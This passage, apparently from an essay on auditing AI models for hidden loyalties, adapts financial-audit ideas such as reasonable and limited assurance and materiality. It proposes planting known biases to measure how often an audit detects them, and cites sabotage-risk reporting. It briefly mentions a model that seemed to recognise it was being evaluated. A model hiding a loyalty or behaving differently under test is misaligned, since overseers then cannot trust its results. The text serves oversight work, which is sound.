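Published reports already contain parts of this. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". This leaves room for doubt, but one reader could take "very low" to mean 1% and another 0.01%. In its outside review of the report, METR (2025) listed the unpublished documents, written answers and interviews it had relied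 on, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on them. An auditor reporting on a hidden loyalty could do the same, so readers know which conclusions they can't check.

### What "reasonable assurance" would mean for a model

Financial auditors usually offer *reasonable assurance*, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. For some engagements they offer only *limited assurance*, and typically write that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a misstatement. AI auditing has no agreed standard of its own, so applying these terms to hidden loyalties is an inference from accounting practice.

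On that reading, an auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer followed its procedures. A clean result from tests of the model is closer to limited assurance, and the report should give the tests' measured detection rates beside it. Calling it reasonable assurance would imply more confidence than any blind trial has yet justified for subtle loyalties.

Accountants decide in advance how large an error must be to count as "material", meaning that it would matter to readers of the accounts. The buyer and the auditor of the bid-comparing model could likewise agree beforehand on the smallest bias worth finding, and then plant biases of that size to check that the audit can find them.

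Scholl warns in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* against taking too much comfort from the comparison with finance. He notes that the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. The penalties for lenient credit ratings came years after the ratings. A reader commented under his essay that the rating agencies could at least read every loan, whereas an AI auditor understands only part of what happens inside a model. Both points are good reasons to ask for measured detection rates, which a buyer can judge without relying on the auditor's reputation.

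Financial auditors can also decline to give an opinion if they can't obtain enough evidence. Apollo did something similar when a model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. If the bid-comparing model recognised most of the auditor's tests, or the developer withheld the records she needed, she should say that she couldn't reach a conclusion and explain why.
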